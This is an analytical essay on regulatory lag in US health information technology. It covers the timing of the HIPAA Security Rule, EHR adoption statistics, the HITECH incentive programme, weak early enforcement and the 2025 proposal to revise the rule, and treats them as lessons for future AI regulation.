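# Regulatory lag in health information technology and what it predicts for AI rules

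## What is regulatory lag, and how is a US health technology rule made?

Regulatory lag is the time between the appearance of a technology, or a harm it causes, and the day a binding, enforced and current rule covers it. American medicine's move from paper charts to electronic health records (EHRs) is a useful case because the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued three sets of rules at different points in the change. In 2003, before most hospitals had EHRs, it finished the HIPAA Security Rule on safeguards for electronic patient data. In 2009, as hospitals were buying EHR software, it issued the breach notification rule, which requires organisations to tell patients when their records leak. In 2020, when nearly every hospital already had an EHR, it published the information-blocking rules against practices that obstruct access to, or exchange of, electronic records.

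HHS wrote all three rules under the same procedural law, so procedure alone cannot explain the differences in their timing. Whether a rule counts as early or late depends on what is being timed and from what starting point.

### Three statutes and four offices

Each set of rules is based on a statute. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), a law on keeping health insurance between jobs, also authorised HHS to write privacy and security rules for health information. Under the HITECH Act of 2009, the government paid hospitals and doctors to adopt EHRs. The act also strengthened HIPAA's protections and introduced the duty to report breaches. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a broad law on medical research and the approval of drugs and devices, also prohibited information blocking.

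HIPAA applies to health plans, payment clearinghouses and most providers, known as covered entities. It also applies to their business associates, the contractors that handle patient data for them. The identifiable data these organizations hold is called protected health information (PHI).

Four offices inside HHS share the work. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) investigates HIPAA complaints and imposes penalties. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the large public insurance programmes and paid out the EHR incentives through them. The national coordinator's office for health IT (ONC) wrote the information-blocking rules and sets the criteria for certified EHRs, the tested products that providers needed to earn the incentive payments. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) investigates fraud and, since the Cures Act, information blocking.

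### From statute to enforced rule

Congress sometimes orders an agency to regulate a subject on a set schedule, as it did with health records. More often, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), an agency surveys its own field and decides what to regulate first, in response to events such as a new technology, an accident, a petition or a lawsuit. The resulting rules can have the force of law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, and agencies must follow a set procedure to make them.

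Most of that procedure comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency drafts a proposed rule and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with its reasons and legal authority. Anyone may then comment. The Act sets no minimum comment period, but a presidential order recommends at least 60 days, as Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) notes. Agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days, or 180 or more for complicated rules. The agency must base its decision on the record of data, expert opinion and argument, not on the number of comments for or against, and it must answer the major criticisms in print. If the comments persuade it to change the rule substantially, it may publish a supplemental proposal and invite comments again.

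The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews "significant" rules twice, before the proposal and before the final rule. A rule can be significant because of its economic effects or because it raises important policy issues, and the agency has to supply estimates of its costs and benefits. Each review generally takes up to 90 days, and the office may extend it once, by 30 days.

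Then the agency publishes the final rule. A significant rule takes effect no sooner than 60 days later, and other rules generally after 30. Congress can use the interval to strike down a major rule. Hospitals don't have to comply until the compliance date, which the agency sets separately from the effective date and often years ahead. For the Security Rule of 2003, HHS chose compliance dates in 2005 and 2006.

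Two 90-day reviews, a 60-day comment period and a final 60-day wait add up to 300 days. When a rulemaking takes several years, most of that time therefore falls outside these periods and goes to drafting, estimating costs, answering comments or waiting while other priorities come first.

An agency with "good cause" can skip the proposal and issue an interim final rule, which generally takes effect immediately. The agency takes comments afterwards and promises to amend the rule if they warrant it. Agencies often use these rules when a statute sets a short deadline, according to Newman's *The Essential Guide to the Regulatory Process*. HHS used one for breach notification in 2009. But affected organisations can't formally comment until the rule already binds them, and the agency finds its drafting mistakes only once the rule is in force.

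After the compliance date, the agency can investigate and fine. It can also publish guidance on what the rule means, but guidance cannot add new duties. How much of this agencies do varies widely. *HIPAA at 25 Remains a Work in Progress*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that by the end of March 2021 OCR had received almost 260,000 HIPAA complaints and had settled or imposed penalties in 99 cases, for more than $135 million in all. Complaints therefore seldom ended in a payment, but 99 is not a count of violations, because OCR can also order corrective measures without a fine.

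The last stage is revision. An agency that wants to amend or revoke a rule has to go through notice and comment again. Courts can make an agency reconsider a rule by setting it aside and sending it back, and in certain cases people can sue an agency head for failing to act in time.

### The parts of lag

Any of these stages can delay a rule, and so can the two before them, when nobody has noticed the problem yet or Congress hasn't acted on it. To see why it helps to keep the stages separate, suppose manufacturers start selling a wireless bedside monitor that sends patients' readings across the hospital network, and two countries each write a rule for it.

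| Part of lag | Starts with | Ends with | Country A (years) | Country B (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | the technology or harm appearing | lawmakers or officials accepting that it needs a rule | 1 | 1 |
| Legislative | that acceptance | the statute | 1 | 1 |
| Rulemaking | the statute | the final rule | 6 | 1 |
| Compliance | the final rule | the compliance date | 1 | 2 |
| Enforcement | the compliance date | the first real checks or penalties | 1 | 5 |
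| Total | | | 10 | 10 |

Both countries took ten years. In Country A, hospitals buy monitors for eight years without knowing what standard the government will set, and they may have to throw some of them out. In Country B, hospitals know the standard by year three and must meet it from year five, but nobody checks for the next five years, so only the careful ones comply. A statutory deadline would have helped Country A a good deal but not Country B, which needed inspectors and the money to pay them.

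Revision lag, the sixth part, doesn't belong in the sum because it starts when the rule is final and has no fixed end. If manufacturers connect the monitors to nurses' phones in year 12 and both rules cover only the hospital's own network, both countries will have a gap again, however well they did the first time.

### Late compared with what?

The table measures lag from when "the technology or harm" appears, which leaves the starting point open. Suppose hospitals first used the monitors in year 0, the first publicly known injury came in year 6, and half of all hospitals had the monitors by year 9. Country A's rule, which binds hospitals from year 9, is nine years late measured from first use, three years late measured from the first known injury, and on time measured from widespread use. By the same measures, Country B's rule, binding from year 5, is five years late, one year early, and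 four years early.

The best reference point depends on the question. First use suits the question of whether makers could have designed the product around the rule, and widespread use suits the question of how many patients went without protection. First visible harm suits the question of whether officials ignored a warning. Reactive rules, which officials write after harm has become visible, are late by this measure almost by definition. This measure is also the easiest of the three to distort, because harm becomes visible only if somebody reports it. Where no one has a duty to report, the first known injury may come long after the first real one, and the rule will then look more prompt than it was.

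Assessments of HIPAA split in much this way. In The Regulatory Review's *Chasing Technology for 25 Years*, the law professor Nicolas Terry argues that HIPAA has always been catching up with technology. Few providers used any information technology when Congress passed it, and by the time the rules had caught up with electronic records, patients were generating health data on phones and wearables. HIPAA mostly doesn't cover that data because the companies collecting it are seldom covered entities or business associates. Anita Allen, the law professor who wrote the essay with the complaint figures above, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She counts HIPAA's capacity for change among its greatest strengths, since lawmakers and regulators have amended it repeatedly, including in 2008, 2009 and 2013. The two largely agree on the facts, but Terry judges HIPAA against all health data, wherever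 people produce it, while Allen looks at how often Congress and HHS have revised the law, which they can do many times without covering most of a new technology.

### Two ideas about timing

Two ideas from the literature on technology and law bear on how early a rule ought to come, and they pull in different directions.

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than law and that the gap is growing. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects the arguments for it. One is that computing power, DNA sequencing and nanotechnology patents had grown very quickly for years, while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower to react. Another is that lawmakers often write statutes as if circumstances won't change. In US air pollution law, for example, Congress tied states' clean-up duties to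 the existing ozone standard and made no allowance for a new one, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically.

Andrew Askland's introduction to the book gives two replies to the objection that law could wait until a technology crosses some threshold of impact. The first is that regulators who follow a technology from the start will understand it better when they have to act. The second is lock-in, which means that a design becomes very hard to change once other systems and habits have grown up around it, even if everyone can see that a different design would have been better.

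The lock-in argument seems the stronger part of the case. The growth figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because transistor counts and patent filings measure how fast a technology improves, and a rule goes out of date only when the improvement affects something the rule depends on. After many doublings of computing power, a requirement to use one named encryption method would probably be out of date, while a requirement to control who can open a patient's file might not be.

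The Collingridge dilemma gives a reason to be wary of regulating early. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people seldom know a technology's harms while they can still change it. Early on, the technology is easy to steer but its effects are unknown, and once the effects are plain, control "has become costly and slow", in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Decades later anyone could see the pollution, but too much else had come to depend on the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, adds that waiting teaches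 so much because a technology's effects only show up as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life.

Collingridge's solution was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that their mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. Genus and Stirling find that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with remedies like this one. Croy does engage with it, and objects that being able to correct a decision costs money. Nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some prediction of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says is impossible early on. Croy also thinks the dilemma is too stark, since knowledge comes by degrees. For example, people could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of a petrol car in 1908.

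Health records look more like the electric car. EHRs were new to most hospitals in 1996, but snooping, theft and lost files were familiar problems, and HHS could write rules against them without foreseeing ransomware. But it couldn't make the rules easy to correct. Collingridge was writing about technologies, but American rules do poorly on his test too, because an agency usually has to repeat the whole notice-and-comment process to fix a mistake. Writing a rule early makes much more sense when the agency can revise it quickly. Marchant and colleagues' remedies include sunset clauses, which make a rule expire unless somebody renews it, and mandatory periodic reviews. Either could limit revision lag by setting a date for revisiting the rule, though an agency can hold a review on schedule and still leave the text unchanged.

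## How fast did electronic health records spread?

Most American hospitals moved from paper, or a mix of paper and software, to full EHRs between 2010 and 2016. Adoption figures usually come from ONC, which draws on separate surveys of hospitals and doctors. The series below, from ONC's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026), covers non-federal acute care hospitals and office-based physicians.

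| Year | Hospitals with an EHR | Measure | Office-based physicians with an EHR | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | basic | 17% | basic |
| 2010 | 16% | basic | 28% | basic |
| 2012 | 44% | basic | 40% | basic |
| 2014 | 76% | basic | 51% | basic |
| 2016 | 88% | basic | 77% | certified |
| 2018 | 98% | basic | 82% | certified |
| 2020 | 99% | certified | 82% | certified |
| 2022 | 99% | certified | 84% | certified |
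| 2024 | 99% | certified | 91% | certified |

Hospital adoption of electronic health records rose about 3.5 percentage points a year from 2008 to 2010 and 15 points a year from 2010 to 2014. Nearly all of the apparent 26-point jump in physician adoption between 2014 and 2016 comes from a change in what ONC counted.

### Basic and certified EHRs

An older, undated version of the same page, ONC's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records*, defines a hospital's "basic" EHR as one with ten functions on computer at the main site: patient demographics, physician notes, nursing assessments, problem lists, medication lists, discharge summaries, advance directives, medication orders, laboratory results and radiology results. The list for a doctor's office is shorter. A "certified" EHR is a product that meets the capability and security requirements HHS adopted,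 so a hospital could own one well before its doctors typed their notes into it.

In 2012, 91% of hospitals had a certified EHR and 44% had a basic one, according to ONC's *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026). By 2018 both measures stood at 98% or 99%, so switching between them barely affects the hospital column. The switch matters a great deal for physicians. According to ONC's *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026), 74% of them already had a certified EHR in 2014, and the real gain by 2016 was 3 points.

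The older ONC page changed measures for both groups in 2014, so its hospital figure rises from 59% in 2013 to 97% in 2014. That 2014 figure is 21 points higher than the one in the 2026 series.

Published figures also differ for measures with the same name. For hospitals with a basic EHR in 2015, the American Hospital Association (2017) reports 80.5%, while *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* reports 83.8%. *Pre-pandemic assessment* found that the share of hospitals with a basic EHR rose from 6.6% to 81.2% over the decade to 2019. ONC reported 12% for the study's first year and 98% by 2018. Both of the study's figures are lower, probably because it counted more strictly or included a wider set of hospitals.

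In 2019, 15% of physicians didn't know whether their software was certified, which pulled the figure for certified EHR use on the older ONC page down to 72%. *NEHRS Results and Publications*, from CDC, the federal public health agency that ran the physician survey, puts the share of physicians with a certified EHR in 2024 at 83.6%. ONC's figure is 91%, though both agencies found that 95% used an EHR of some kind. Different handling of the "don't know" answers could explain the gap. New data are not going to settle this soon, because CDC ended the physician survey in 2024 and ONC has described its 2026 briefs on hospitals and physicians as its final formal reports on adoption.

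### How many hospitals had EHRs before the payments?

The 9% at the top of the table greatly affects how fast adoption appears to have grown. It comes from a 2009 study led by the health policy researcher Ashish Jha, which counted a hospital as having an electronic record only if it had all ten basic functions in at least one clinical unit. A hospital with nine counted the same as one with none. In *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH*, Everson, Rubin and Friedman (2020) used the 2008 survey data and other sources from the period to work out the adoption rate under other reasonable definitions.

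| What counts as adoption in 2008 | Result |
|---|---|
| All ten basic functions | 9% of hospitals |
| Hospital says its EHR is fully in place | 17% of hospitals |
| All ten functions, allowing for errors in survey answers | 30% of hospitals |
| Stage 3 or higher on an industry scale from 0 to 7 | 42% of hospitals |
| Average share of the ten functions in place | 58% of functions |
| Hospital says its EHR is at least partly in place | 73% of hospitals |

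Only 8% of hospitals had none of the ten functions, and 28% had eight or nine. But officials and journalists often dropped the word "basic", which made it sound as if nine in ten hospitals worked entirely on paper. GAO, which audits for Congress, did much the same in *Electronic Health Records* (2013), citing estimates that 91% of hospitals "had not adopted EHRs" as of 2009.

Everson and colleagues are right that 9% was the lowest figure the data could support, but their 30% is on the high side. It includes hospitals that lacked both physician notes and electronic medication orders, which were among the hardest functions to introduce because they change how doctors work. In 2008, only 27% of hospitals had physician notes on computer, while 84% had patient demographics.

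The best measure of adoption for judging a rule's timing depends on the rule. A security rule matters as soon as a hospital keeps any patient data on a computer, and by 2008 nearly three-quarters of hospitals had at least part of an EHR. A rule on sharing whole records matters once whole records exist, and the share of hospitals with a basic EHR did not pass half until 2013. Among physicians, the share passed half in 2010 for any EHR and in 2014 for a basic one.

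### Meaningful use

The jump after 2010 coincided with a large federal programme under the HITECH Act. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and for poorer Americans, paid providers who showed "meaningful use" of a certified EHR. CMS (2010) defined the term in a rule that set the criteria in stages. Providers had to record specified patient data, build decision support (such as alerts) into care, exchange health information and report quality data, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*.

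Eligibility for payments depended on the type of hospital (American Hospital Association, 2016). Acute care hospitals and critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, could get money from both Medicare and Medicaid. Children's and cancer hospitals could get it from Medicaid, while rehabilitation, long-term care and psychiatric hospitals were not eligible. According to Everson and colleagues, participating physicians received about $31,000 each on average and hospitals $3.3 million, and 98% of eligible hospitals took part, compared with 60% of eligible office-based providers.

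Medicare and Medicaid paid $37.9 billion in EHR incentives from January 2011 to October 2018, according to CMS's *Combined Medicare And Medicaid Payments by State* (2018). Medicare paid $24.8 billion and Medicaid paid $13.1 billion. Medicaid's total included $7.2 billion for "adopting, implementing or upgrading" a certified EHR, which providers could receive before they had to prove meaningful use. CMS had renamed the programme Promoting Interoperability by the time it issued the document.

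CMS relied largely on providers' own reports when it paid them. From a sample of payments to physicians and other professionals, HHS OIG estimated that CMS had wrongly paid $729.4 million, 12% of the total under review, to people who had not met the requirements. This estimate is a reason for some caution about the number of providers who claimed meaningful use, though it is weak evidence of whether they had bought the software.

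The HITECH Act required Medicare to cut its payments to eligible providers who were not meaningful users of EHRs, starting in October 2014 (fiscal year 2015) for hospitals and January 2015 for physicians. By 2014, 99% of hospitals and 74% of physicians already had a certified EHR. So if the penalties led hospitals to buy certified software, it must have been mainly through the threat of cuts.

### Did the payments cause the rise?

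EHR use was growing before 2011, so some of the later growth would have happened without the programme. To estimate the programme's effect, Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) compared adoption in hospitals that could get the money and hospitals that could not, both before the programme (2008 to 2010) and after it began (2011 to 2015). Jha also led the study behind the 9% figure. The sample had 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. The yearly gains in the table come from the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

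| | Yearly gain, 2008–10 | Yearly gain, 2011–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

Assuming that adoption at eligible hospitals would have sped up by the same 3.2 points without the programme, the programme added about 8 points a year (11.0 minus 3.2).

A rough projection suggests that the programme brought EHR adoption forward by about five years. Without it, eligible hospitals would have gained about 6.4 points a year (their old 3.2 plus the comparison group's 3.2), rising from 16% in 2010 to 48% in 2015 and 80% in about 2020. They actually reached about 80% in 2015. The projection crudely assumes steady growth, but it fits the evidence better than the claim in Health Data Management's account of the study that hospitals would not have adopted EHRs without the money.

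The comparison group is the weakest part of the design, because psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals do different work from acute care hospitals and started further behind. Around the time of the act, 12% of acute care hospitals had a basic EHR, compared with 6% of long-term care hospitals, 4% of rehabilitation hospitals and 2% of psychiatric hospitals. New technologies usually spread slowly at first and then faster, and the acute care hospitals may already have been close to the faster stage. If so, some of the growth that the study attributes to the programme would have happened without it.

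Spillovers, by contrast, probably make the estimate too low. Ineligible hospitals could buy products that vendors had developed and certified for eligible hospitals, and some belonged to the same hospital groups. If the programme helped them too, subtracting their gains removes part of its effect.

The study also cannot separate the effect of the payments from that of the threatened penalties, because eligible hospitals faced both and ineligible hospitals faced neither. A trade report, Relias Media's *HITECH Incentives Made a Difference in Hospital EHR Adoption* (2017), took the result as proof that payments work at least as well as penalties, but the study's design does not support that conclusion.

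It is harder to judge how much the result depends on the definition of adoption. The pre-2011 gain of 3.2 points a year is close to the 3.5 in ONC's basic series, so the study seems to use that measure or a very similar one. A hospital with nine functions in 2008 would then count as a full adopter after adding one more. Everson and colleagues warn that relying on the 9% baseline can lead people to overestimate what an incentive programme achieved. Their warning applies more to the amount of computerisation than to its timing, since the comparison hospitals also had to meet a threshold to count as adopters.

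Adler-Milstein and Jha also cautioned that "real challenges remain, particularly in the domains of interoperability and usability," in a passage quoted by Healthcare Dive. Their study measures how quickly hospitals installed EHRs, and a fast installation could still leave doctors with software that was hard to use and exchanged records poorly with other hospitals.

### Who chose the speed?

Even if the true effect was only half the estimate, public money was a major reason hospitals adopted electronic records so quickly. It mattered less for physicians. The share of physicians using some kind of EHR rose from 21% in 2004 to 51% in 2010, about 5 points a year, before the government made any payments. From 2010 to 2014 it rose about 8 points a year. Congress did not start the move to electronic records, and neither Congress nor HHS could choose when patient data first went onto computers.

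The facilities the programme left out suggest how adoption might have gone without it. In 2024, 68% of mental health and addiction treatment facilities kept only electronic records and 25% used both electronic and paper records, according to Hooper Lundy's *ONC Data Brief on EHR Adoption*. TechTarget reports that the all-electronic share was 38% among facilities run by state governments.

Electronic health records are an awkward example of the pacing problem because the government was largely paying for their rapid spread. Congress passed HITECH in February 2009, CMS finished the main rule in 2010, and Medicaid payments began in January 2011, followed by Medicare payments in May. HHS could predict roughly when hospitals would buy because it was writing the conditions for paying them. It was also responsible for the security, breach and, later, information-blocking rules, so it could estimate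 when those rules would be needed and build some requirements into certified products.

Congress could also have spread the payments over a longer period, or held some back until HHS finished the rules it wanted. Hospitals would probably have bought EHRs more slowly, and patients would have waited longer for any benefits from them, but the rules would have lagged less behind adoption.

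## Was the HIPAA Security Rule late?

HHS finished the HIPAA Security Rule five years after its statutory deadline, but hospitals still had to comply about eight years before half of them had a basic EHR. The more damaging delays came afterwards. HHS carried out no compliance reviews for more than two years after the compliance date, and most of the rule's technical requirements have not changed since 2003.

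### Six and a half years to a final rule

President Clinton signed HIPAA on 21 August 1996. The law gave the HHS secretary 18 months to adopt most of its standards, including those on security, according to the statutory text in the Social Security Administration's *Timetables for Adoption of Standards*. The deadline was therefore 21 February 1998.

| Date | Step | Time since HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
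| 21 February 1998 | Statutory deadline | 1 year 6 months |
| 12 August 1998 | Proposed rule | almost 2 years |
| 20 February 2003 | Final rule | 6 years 6 months |
| 21 April 2005 | Compliance date for most organisations | 8 years 8 months |
| 21 April 2006 | Compliance date for small health plans | 9 years 8 months |

(The compliance dates come from the summary of the final rule. The legal text has 20 April in both years.)

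Congress set the gap between the last three rows, giving most organisations two years to comply and small health plans three, so HHS had no say over it. If HHS had published on time, hospitals would have had to comply by about April 2000.

On an early web page about its plans, HHS warned that the more difficult and controversial parts of the package would probably take longer than the law allowed. Congress had told HHS to adopt standards from accredited industry bodies where they existed, but the department had to write its own security standards because none was suitable. HHS's *Health Insurance Reform* (2003), which contains the final rule, describes the existing standards as too narrow or too closely tied to particular technologies.

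In the preamble, HHS explained at length why it had changed its proposal but said little about why the rule was late. It had about 2,350 comments to answer. Some commenters asked it to delay the Security Rule until there was a national law or rule on medical privacy. Congress missed its August 1999 deadline to pass such a law, so HHS had to write the Privacy Rule itself. It proposed that rule in November 1999, finished it in December 2000 and amended it in August 2002. HHS issued the final Security Rule six months later, after rewriting it to cover the same kinds of information and the same contractors as the Privacy Rule.

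In November 1999 William Braithwaite, a senior adviser on health information policy, told a conference that the security rule was delayed because HHS needed to harmonise it with the privacy rule and because the industry had no standard for electronic signatures, according to Relias Media's *Ready, set, wait! HCFA delays release dates for security regs*. The first reason is better, since hospitals would otherwise have had to write one set of contracts and staff policies for privacy and a slightly different set for security. The second is weak because HHS eventually took electronic signatures out of the final rule and deferred them, which it could presumably have done in 1999.

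Harmonising doesn't account for all of the time either. Officials kept announcing dates and missing them. In 1999 they expected to publish around March 2000. A timetable that HHS issued after finishing the Privacy Rule left the security date blank. Diagnostic Imaging's *HIPAA Security Rule fails to materialize by deadline* lists further missed dates in December 2001, February 2002 and August 2002. Public Health Service minutes show a doctors' representative still asking for the final rule at a hearing in September 2002. GAO (2003) found that HHS had complied with the procedural requirements for issuing the rule, but those requirements concern matters such as cost analysis, so a late rule can still meet them.

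The proposal did some good in the meantime. HHS reported that some organisations had used it as the best guidance available, and that vendors had a reasonable idea of what was coming. Gartner, a technology research firm that HHS consulted, expected compliance to cost about the same as it would have in 1998, because money organisations had already spent on security would offset a cost increase of less than 10%. But the proposal was not binding, and the hospitals that ignored it probably had the weakest security.

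### What the rule asks for

The Security Rule applies to electronic PHI, whether stored or sent. Paper records fall under the Privacy Rule alone. The Security Rule has 18 standards in three groups, and most standards come with more detailed measures, which HHS calls implementation specifications.

| Safeguards | Standards | Examples of required measures | Examples of addressable measures |
|---|---|---|---|
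| Administrative | 9 | Risk analysis, data backup plan | Password management, log-in monitoring |
| Physical | 4 | Wiping disks before reuse | Building security plan |
| Technical | 5 | A unique identity for each user | Automatic logoff, encryption |

An organisation must start with a risk analysis, working out where and how its electronic PHI is exposed, and then reduce those risks to a reasonable level. It must also review its measures from time to time and update them as threats change. HHS described this process as the foundation for all the other standards, because its results determine how much an organisation must do under each.

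The final rule introduced the distinction between "required" and "addressable" measures. The 1998 proposal had 69 mandatory features, which many commenters called too burdensome. HHS cut the mandatory list to 13 by its own count and made 22 other measures addressable.

HHS had proposed requiring encryption for health data crossing open networks, such as the internet or dial-up telephone lines. Most commenters on this proposal wanted encryption to be optional except on the internet. They wrote that very few breaches were known to have happened over dial-up lines and that encryption could be expensive and slow systems down. Only one suggested encrypting most outside traffic. HHS agreed about dial-up and added that small and rural practices had no simple way to exchange encrypted email with patients. It therefore made encryption addressable for data in transit and in storage.

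A clinic must therefore ask whether encryption is reasonable and appropriate, given its risks, its size and the cost. If so, it must encrypt. Otherwise, it must write down why not and use an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. It may go without either only if it can still meet the broader standard. In 2005, a two-doctor practice with one computer in a locked office and no internet connection could reasonably have decided against encrypting the disk. A hospital whose nurses took patient files home on laptops would have found that decision hard to justify if it had done an honest risk analysis.

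"Addressable" doesn't mean optional. But from outside, a practice that never considered encryption looks much the same as one that considered it carefully and decided against it. Only an investigator who asks for the paperwork can tell them apart.

### Why HHS named no technologies

HHS kept the rule neutral between technologies mainly because technology was changing quickly, and partly because the same text had to cover single-doctor offices and national insurers. Many commenters warned that specific requirements would soon be obsolete and might discourage better methods. HHS declined even to set a minimum strength for encryption, because attackers were getting so much better at trying every possible key that any figure would soon be out of date. Part of its own 1998 draft was already dated. The draft had suggested checking data by "double keying", or entering it twice, which commenters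 said people generally associated with punched cards.

A minority of commenters objected to such general standards. Some argued that they left the real decisions to the organisations HHS was supposed to be regulating, at the expense of patients' privacy. Others thought that every organisation would end up with its own procedures, with no real gain in security. HHS answered that organisations could choose their technology but could not set their own rules.

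HHS was probably right not to set a minimum encryption strength in 2003, because it took nearly 22 years to propose new encryption requirements and the old minimum might have stayed in force that whole time. General wording suits an agency that revises its rules slowly, but it relies on each hospital to keep its safeguards current through its own risk analysis. Hospitals that do this analysis properly and often will adopt new safeguards without a rule change, but the rule requires very little in practice of those that don't. A technology-neutral rule therefore needs more compliance checks than a specific one.

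### Before most hospitals had EHRs

Few hospitals had a full electronic record when they had to start complying with the rule in April 2005. Hospitals that bought software with federal money from 2011 onwards, and the companies that sold it, already knew what security duties came with it. By that measure, HHS did better than agencies usually do with a new technology.

The Security Rule isn't specifically about EHRs, however, and HIPAA's aim was to move insurance claims from paper to electronic form. Many hospitals must have kept billing and laboratory data on computers for years before they had even part of an EHR. Officials were also warned in 1997, when the National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, published a report on protecting electronic health information. HHS drew on that report in choosing the 13 required measures, but no one had to comply with the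 rule until eight years after the report came out.

It is hard to say how much harm those years did, since no federal rule made hospitals report breaches until 2009.

### More than two years without a review

The final Security Rule contained no enforcement provisions, which HHS expected to issue in a later rule. In October 2003, HHS made CMS responsible for enforcing the Security Rule, while OCR enforced the Privacy Rule. The enforcement rule took effect in March 2006, almost a year after hospitals had to comply with the Security Rule.

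CMS was slow to use its new powers. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nationwide Review of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Health Insurance* (2008) found that by 24 August 2007 CMS had not done any compliance reviews and had no procedures for doing them. It relied on complaints instead, and received few. The auditors counted 413 complaints to CMS by October 2005, compared with more than 16,000 to OCR. The 413 probably included complaints that were not about security, because CMS also enforced HIPAA's standards for electronic claims. In June 2008 CMS reported "more than 300" security complaints.

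A lack of complaints is weak evidence of good security. Patients may notice when a clinic mails their results to the wrong address, but they can't see whether it checks its access logs. The HHS Office of Inspector General audited one hospital, began audits at seven others, and found significant weaknesses that complaints would not generally have revealed.

CMS rejected the finding but accepted the recommendation to set up reviews. It argued that its complaint process had encouraged voluntary compliance, because organisations had fixed problems quickly when contacted and few if any had broken the rule on purpose. It also thought the auditors had given too little credit to education and outreach, and it pointed out that it had hired PricewaterhouseCoopers in 2007 to carry out on-site reviews. CMS was reasonable to say that reviews are only one tool, and the auditors themselves praised its handling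 of complaints. But its evidence came from organisations that had drawn complaints, so it showed little about the others.

The first payment came in July 2008, more than three years after the compliance date. Providence Health & Services, a Seattle-based hospital group, agreed to pay $100,000 after the loss and theft of unencrypted backup tapes and laptops.

In July 2009 HHS moved enforcement of the Security Rule to OCR so that one office would handle both privacy and security. The inspector general's follow-up report in May 2011 covered the seven hospital audits, in which auditors found 151 weaknesses and rated 124 of them high impact. Seven hospitals are too few to estimate a national rate. The report also criticized OCR, which said it had a process for opening reviews without a complaint but gave the auditors no evidence of using it.

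The HITECH Act had meanwhile ordered HHS to carry out periodic audits. In a pilot round in 2011 and 2012, OCR audited 115 organisations and found that about two-thirds had no complete and accurate risk analysis. In a second round, in 2016 and 2017, it audited 166 covered entities and 41 business associates, some on privacy and some on security. OCR reported in 2020 that only 14% of the covered entities and 17% of the business associates it checked on risk analysis were substantially meeting the requirement.

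These figures probably make security look somewhat worse than it was, because OCR judged documents, and a hospital can have decent security and poor records. They still reflect badly on this rule in particular, because more than a decade after the compliance date, most of the audited organisations were falling short on the step meant to identify the safeguards they needed. In 2024 the inspector general found that the audits had tested only 8 of the 180 requirements in the HIPAA rules, and none of the physical or technical safeguards.

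The HITECH Act gave HHS three years to write a rule on sharing HIPAA penalties with the people harmed, but the rule still doesn't exist. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, HHS now plans to propose one in November 2027, more than 15 years after the deadline.

### The slow revision

HIPAA requires the secretary of HHS to review the standards and change them as appropriate, but no more than once every 12 months, and it sets no minimum frequency for revisions. HHS last revised the Security Rule in 2013, when it made business associates directly liable for following the rule. Before the HITECH Act, these contractors were bound only by their agreements with covered entities. The 2013 revision hardly changed the safeguards, and encryption stayed addressable.

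The old wording also made the rule harder to enforce. In 2003 HHS chose general language to give hospitals flexibility, so the rule calls for "a mechanism" to encrypt data. OCR fined the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas about $4.3 million after the theft of an unencrypted laptop and the loss of two unencrypted USB drives. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the penalty, partly because it found that MD Anderson had such a mechanism, even though staff had not used it on those devices.

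On 6 January 2025 HHS (2025) published a proposal to rewrite much of the rule. It would require encryption, with limited exceptions, and multi-factor login, meaning a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. It would largely abolish the difference between required and addressable measures. Organisations would also have to keep an inventory of their technology and map how patient data moves through it. They would have 180 days after the rule took effect to comply, and longer to amend their contracts with business associates.

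HHS's reasons were that care now depends on computers at almost every stage and that large breaches and ransomware attacks have grown sharply. The attackers who crippled the claims processor Change Healthcare in 2024 got in through a server without multi-factor login. OCR's investigators also kept finding the same failures, and HHS had concluded that voluntary guidance wasn't enough. On encryption, it argued that most software now has it built in and that cheap tools exist for the rest. The objections that had persuaded it in 2003 were therefore mostly out of date, and most organisations should already be encrypting under the existing rule.

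The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, about twice as many as the one in 1998. In December 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations wrote to HHS asking it to withdraw the proposal. They objected mainly to the cost, which HHS estimated at about $9 billion in the first year, and to the short time allowed for compliance. Small and rural hospitals have the least money and the fewest security staff, so both problems are worse for them.

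Encryption and multi-factor login seem easy to defend, but the 180-day compliance period is much harder. HHS justified it by saying that most of the duties already exist, which is largely true in law. But OCR's own audits suggest that many organisations never carried out those duties. They would start far behind and have about a quarter of the time that Congress gave everyone in 2003. HHS could probably meet much of the objection by requiring a few basic measures soon and phasing in the rest.

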